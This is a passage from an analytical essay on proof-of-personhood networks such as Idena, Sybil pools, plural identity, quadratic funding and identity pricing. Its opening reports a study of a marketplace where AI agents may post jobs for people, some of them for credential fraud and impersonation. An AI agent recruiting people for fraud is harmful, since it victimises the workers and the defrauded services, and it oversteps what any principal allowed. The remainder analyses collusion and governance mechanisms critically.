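Hiring people is also becoming easier to automate. Porcelli cites *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), a study of RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people for tasks. The study covered the 303 job advertisements publicly visible on 20 February. About a third (99) were posted through software interfaces instead of the website. An AI agent would post this way, but a person can too.

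Eight advertisements involved credential or account fraud, at a median of $13 per worker, and one of them had openings for 100 people. Four were for acting under another identity, at a median of $60 an hour. Porcelli follows the study's abstract in giving $25 as the median price for abusive tasks, but the study's breakdown shows that $25 is the median for all the advertisements, including the honest ones.

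The advertisements drew 50,953 applications, although the study's figures suggest that workers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places. The advertisements show that a recruiter can quickly reach many willing people and tell them very little, but they aren't evidence that anyone rents World IDs. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 advertisements, including all those that were posted through software, and workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose.

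## The alternative of many identities, and objections to it

A proof-of-personhood network records only whether each account's holder has passed the test. If 500 accounts have passed and one operator runs 300 of them, the record looks the same as if 500 strangers each ran their own. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this compression: the network reduces a person to "verified" or "not verified" and discards the social and economic ties that would show who acts together.

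They would keep that information. Under plural identity, a person is identified by many overlapping memberships with no single issuer, and people who act as a bloc get less combined weight. Idena's rule of one vote per pool was a crude version of this, since it reduced the votes of accounts known to be tied together.

### Puppets and colluders

The argument depends on treating puppeteering and collusion as one problem. A vote is informative when the voter brings knowledge and wishes that other voters don't share. A thousand bots, or a thousand people hired to vote as instructed, add only one person's opinion. Members of a close family or a disciplined party fall between these voters and independent ones. These cases differ in how well one person's vote predicts another's, and there is no obvious point at which influence becomes control. The same person may also be a puppet in one group and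 a colluder in another. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that neither problem can be solved without solving the other.

That fairly describes what a vote-counting rule can detect, but the conclusion is too strong. Puppeteering also harms the puppets, who lose income they don't know about. Idena protected the network from blocs by cutting each pool to one vote, but operators still held the keys and collected the rewards. Conversely, a private registration booth would help a puppet get their own credential but would do little about a bloc of willing allies.

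### Madison on faction

The paper links collusion to faction, an older worry about democracy. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. He believed the causes of faction could be removed only by abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. He rejected both and proposed to control the effects instead. He thought the size of the United States would help, because a leader who stirred up one state would struggle to stir up the rest.

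Ohlhaver and colleagues reason the same way about online networks. To prevent collusion, someone would have to monitor everyone's conversations and decide which cooperation was bad, or make people so alike that they had no differences to organise around. The paper compares both approaches to the failures of twentieth-century communism and proposes letting groups form while limiting how much any one group can win. But distance no longer separates factions, since people on different continents can follow the same sources and become a bloc without knowing it, so the network needs another way to find the blocs.

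The choice is less stark than this suggests, because secret ballots and bribery laws make votes harder to buy without requiring total surveillance or the breakup of any group.

### Counting support across groups

"Compressed to 0" sketches two "plural attention mechanisms". One gives more prominence to proposals backed by groups that usually disagree. The other, peer prediction, rewards people for honest reports when there is no answer key, for instance by paying each reviewer according to how well their rating helps predict another reviewer's. The hope is that this will bring out expertise. The paper gives no formula for either and leaves the tools and conditions to future work.

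An invented example shows how the first might work. A network has two groups, East and West, with 100 members each, and members may back more than one proposal. Proposal A gets 100 votes, all from East. Proposal B also gets 100 votes, 50 from each group. Under one person, one vote, they tie. Suppose the network instead takes the square root of each group's votes and adds the results:

A: √100 = 10

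B: √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1

B wins. The rationale is that agreement between East and West is less likely to reflect one group's narrow interest or one organiser's instructions. But if ten people with no ties to anyone backed a third proposal, it would score 10 × √1 = 10, the same as A with its 100 voters, so each of the ten would have ten times the influence of an East member.

Ohlhaver and colleagues also expect this to "awaken" puppets. Since cross-group support brings attention, people would have a reason to talk to their opponents and hear things their usual contacts don't tell them. This might help someone who takes part in the network's debates, but it would not help a strong puppet, who solves puzzles for a wage and has never used the account to read or back a proposal.

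### Earlier versions of the idea

Ohlhaver had argued for this alternative before the Idena audit appeared, so one of the audit's authors came to it with a preferred remedy. *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022) proposed "soulbound" tokens, which an account can hold but not sell. A university might issue one to a graduate, or an employer to an employee. Votes from people who share many tokens would count for less. The paper came out in May 2022, the month Idena abandoned equal rewards. It warned that an attacker could always recruit "disinterested humans" as Sybils for little more than the cost of bots, and Idena's pools confirmed this.

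The 2022 proposal's method for replacing a lost key would help puppets directly. Some of a person's communities would be chosen at random, and members of most of those communities would have to approve the replacement. Someone whose operator held the key could therefore get the account back if colleagues and friends vouched for them, but a recruit whose only recorded tie was to the recruiter could not.

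The mathematics grew out of quadratic funding, a way to share a sponsor's money among public projects. A project receives:

Funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If ten people give $1 each, the project gets $100, of which the sponsor pays $90. If one person gives $10, the project gets $10 and the sponsor adds nothing. Someone who spreads $10 over ten fake accounts therefore collects the $90.

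Real people can have a similar effect without cheating. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, explain that the proof of the formula's efficiency assumes isolated, selfish donors and fails even when ordinary people coordinate weakly. They say that "good" natural coordination looks the same mathematically as "bad" planned coordination. Of the three earlier fixes they tested, two did not meet their definition of collusion resistance, and the third could take a person's contribution without adding anything to the project's funding.

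Their own rule discounts contributions from people with ties to one another. One of its designers described an early version in a reply on the forum thread *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?*. In that version, a contribution counts in full if the donor has no link to a given group, but only its square root counts if the donor has even a small link. A $100 gift would count as $10, while a $1 gift would lose nothing. This compresses relationships into "tied" or "not tied", much as proof of personhood compresses people. The designer recommended experimenting with the size of the discount.

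Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, uses a later version. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that 89% of Gitcoin's funding rounds over a year and a half used it, and that it distributed just over $4 million. Six of the eight volunteers they interviewed who ran rounds said the old formula favoured the most popular projects. They explain this with a model in which two people benefit from one project and one person benefits from another. The one person's friends can donate out of sympathy until the second project takes almost the whole fund.

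The adoption figure is good evidence that organisers prefer the new rule. But the researchers were evaluating their own design. Interviews with organisers and simulations of sympathetic donors also cannot show how well the rule would work against an operator who hides the links between accounts. Weyl co-wrote all three supporting papers, so by the theory's own standard their agreement should count for less.

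### Idena's sublinear staking

In May 2022 Idena chose a compromise between equal pay and pay by wealth. Ohlhaver and colleagues leave that experiment to a planned sequel, but Idena's published proposals set out its rules. midenaio (2022), in *IIP-4*, let people add coins to their identity stakes and earn a return on them:

Weight = stake^0.9

Reward = fund × weight / total weight of all accounts

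Stakes did not affect votes. An exponent of 1 would pay in proportion to wealth, and an exponent of 0 would pay every account the same. At the scheme's exponent of 0.9, larger stakes earn a lower rate. In midenaio's model, a stake of 100 coins earns 3.4% per epoch and a stake of 100,000 earns 1.7%. The larger stake still earns about 500 times as much in total, so the scheme is much closer to proportional pay than to equal pay.

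A lower exponent would have helped small savers more, but it would also have helped pools. Someone who divides a fixed sum equally among *k* accounts multiplies its total weight by *k*^(1 − *p*), where *p* is the exponent. With 100 accounts, the weight rises by 58% at an exponent of 0.9 and tenfold at 0.5. A rule that treats accounts more equally favours whoever controls the most accounts, which had been Idena's problem from the start. midenaio rejected 0.5 for this reason and accepted that pools would still earn a better rate than a single account with the same coins.

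The first proposal covered only 18% of the ceremony fund. In July 2022 midenaio proposed the same formula for mining rewards, and modelled its effect on one recent epoch:

| Recipient | Share of mining rewards before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Solo miners | 5.5% | 21.6% |
| Nodes of pools of 2 to 15 | 7.9% | 22.3% |
| Nodes of pools of 16 to 50 | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| Nodes of pools above 50 | 47.2% | 32.1% |
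| Accounts delegated to pools | 33.1% | 18.1% |

Solo miners' share roughly quadruples, but most of them gain nothing. In the model, 419 of the 618 solo miners had stakes of up to 500 coins, and their average reward falls from 46 coins to 44. The 25 with more than 10,000 coins collect about 43% of all solo miners' rewards. On these figures, the change moved money out of large pools, and much of it went to wealthier solo miners.

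Two of Idena's three largest pool networks later shut down. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, the network of unknown origin shut down after the mining change, and the Indonesian pool did so after Idena extended the formula to invitations and puzzles. Staking may well have made their business unprofitable, since a puppet's account now needed capital as well as a worker. But the token's price had also been falling, which would have reduced their profits too.

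People also found new ways to game the rewards. midenaio (2022) reported in *IIP-7* that large pools were mass-producing puzzles from templates, such as stories about someone waking up, which an AI system could learn to solve. By June 2023, newcomers were seeking invitations from members with large stakes because these paid more. They validated an account until it was "verified", closed it to cash in the reward, and looked for another invitation (midenaio, 2023, *IIP-12*).

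### N identities at a cost of N²

Vitalik Buterin has proposed a different compromise, based on the price of extra identities. His *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) links to *Decentralized Society* and makes an argument similar to the Idena paper's, but it is not a response to that paper. "ZK" refers to zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove they hold a valid ID without revealing which one.

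Buterin argues that such proofs don't protect people who can have only one identity. If a platform allows one account per person, nobody can keep a separate pseudonym. A government or employer could also demand the secret that links all of someone's accounts. A limit of five identities would have the same weakness, because everyone would know to ask for all five.

Selling identities at a flat price would give the rich too much power. Someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes, and each vote is worth ten times as much to them because they have more at stake, so their total benefit from voting is 100 times as large. Buterin therefore suggests that if N identities bring N² power, they should cost N². If one identity costs $1, ten cost $100 and a thousand cost $1 million. An ordinary person could afford a pseudonym or two, but a large manipulation campaign would be very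 expensive.

This pricing works in the opposite way to Idena's staking, which pays people more if they spread their coins over several accounts. But an operator can get around it by hiring people. A thousand recruits need a thousand first identities, which cost $1,000 plus wages. For basic income, Buterin would make the first identity free. Charging the operator $1 million would require knowing that the accounts are all under the operator's control, which a personhood check doesn't record.

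Buterin concedes that an exact N² price is hard to achieve. He thinks the nearest practical option is for websites to accept many kinds of ID, such as passports, Google accounts, iris scans and vouching by friends, with no issuer close to controlling the whole market. Each additional ID takes more effort to get, and someone whose injured eyes can't be scanned may still have a passport. However, a recruit could lend an operator several of these IDs.

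### Would power cancel out?

Ohlhaver and colleagues accept that a few people may come to dominate each group. They argue that with enough overlapping groups, these advantages could cancel out and leave power normally distributed, with most people near the average.

This requires different people to dominate different groups. Suppose everyone has a power score in each of *n* groups, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and we average each person's scores. If the correlation between a person's scores in any two groups is *ρ*, the variance of these averages is:

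Variance = (1 − ρ)/n + ρ

With 100 groups and no correlation, the variance is 0.01. The standard deviation, which measures the typical gap between people, falls from 1 to 0.1, so power is nearly equal. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505 and the standard deviation is still 0.71. More groups would barely help, because the variance cannot fall below 0.5.

Some correlation seems unavoidable, since money, education and free time are useful in almost any group. The paper's own example of hidden collusion involves such correlation. The same large asset managers own shares in every major airline, so companies that appear to compete have owners in common.

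### Bought and hidden memberships

Memberships can also be bought. *Decentralized Society* concedes that a dishonest conference could sell attendance tokens, and that enough bribes could give a bot a convincing record of social ties. People could also refuse tokens that would reduce their votes, or keep their memberships private. People want tokens to gain influence inside a group but want to avoid them when voting elsewhere, and the paper considers whether these incentives might balance out. It calls relying on this naive and makes gaming a research priority.

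In the East and West example, East's organiser could falsely register the 50 members who backed only A as two unrelated clubs of 25. Proposal A would then score √50 + √25 + √25 ≈ 17.1 and beat B, which stays at 14.1. Under one person, one vote, the false registration would gain nothing. Rewarding diverse support therefore gives blocs a reason to fake diversity, and an operator who already controls hundreds of verified accounts is well placed to do so.

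*Decentralized Society* suggests several defences against fraud. Long-standing communities such as churches and workplaces could notice impostors and revoke their tokens. Whistleblowers could expose large conspiracies. Attendees could confirm one another's presence at an event through peer prediction, so that a cheat would have to bribe many people instead of one organiser. These defences would make fraud harder, but *Decentralized Society* admits that peer prediction fails when collusion is extremely large, and the whole design is supposed to control large-scale collusion.

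### Privacy, and who defines a group

To discount a bloc, the system needs information about the ties within it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's rejection of surveillance. The software engineer Molly White raised this problem in June 2022 in *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?* (White 2022). Her title comes from the claim in *Decentralized Society* that its system need only be "acceptably non-dystopian" and better than the alternatives, which White called a low bar.

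White's main example was Buterin's suggestion on a podcast that soulbound tokens could help people prove they had no criminal record. Background checks currently take time and money, which limits how often people ask for them. If proof were instant and nearly free, clubs, conferences and games could all demand it, and people with convictions would be shut out of much more of ordinary life. White also objected that people could receive tokens without consent and be unable to remove them, even if the tokens contained private information or abusive images.

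*Decentralized Society* anticipated some of this. It warned that public tokens could expose people to social control and automate red-lining, the refusal of services to disfavoured groups. It proposed storing data off the blockchain and using zero-knowledge proofs to reveal only what a given decision requires. These tools could hide a criminal record from a games company. They don't settle how much a voter must disclose, because a person who can hide a membership can also avoid having their vote discounted for it. The paper acknowledges this conflict but doesn't resolve it.

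A system could avoid asking about memberships by inferring ties from behaviour. *Decentralized Society* describes one method, which treats two donors as connected if they often fund the same projects. This protects their membership lists, but it penalises strangers who independently choose the same good projects, and an operator could make accounts look unrelated by having them donate to different decoy projects.

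Whoever defines the groups can change the result without changing any votes. If officials count East as one group, proposal A scores 10. If they count its northern and southern halves separately, with 50 members in each, A scores 14.1, which ties with B if all of B's eastern voters live in the same half. The discount can also reduce the influence of people who agree for good reasons. Blind users who ask a network to replace its picture puzzles may well belong to the same few associations, and the rule would treat their shared need as a sign of collusion.
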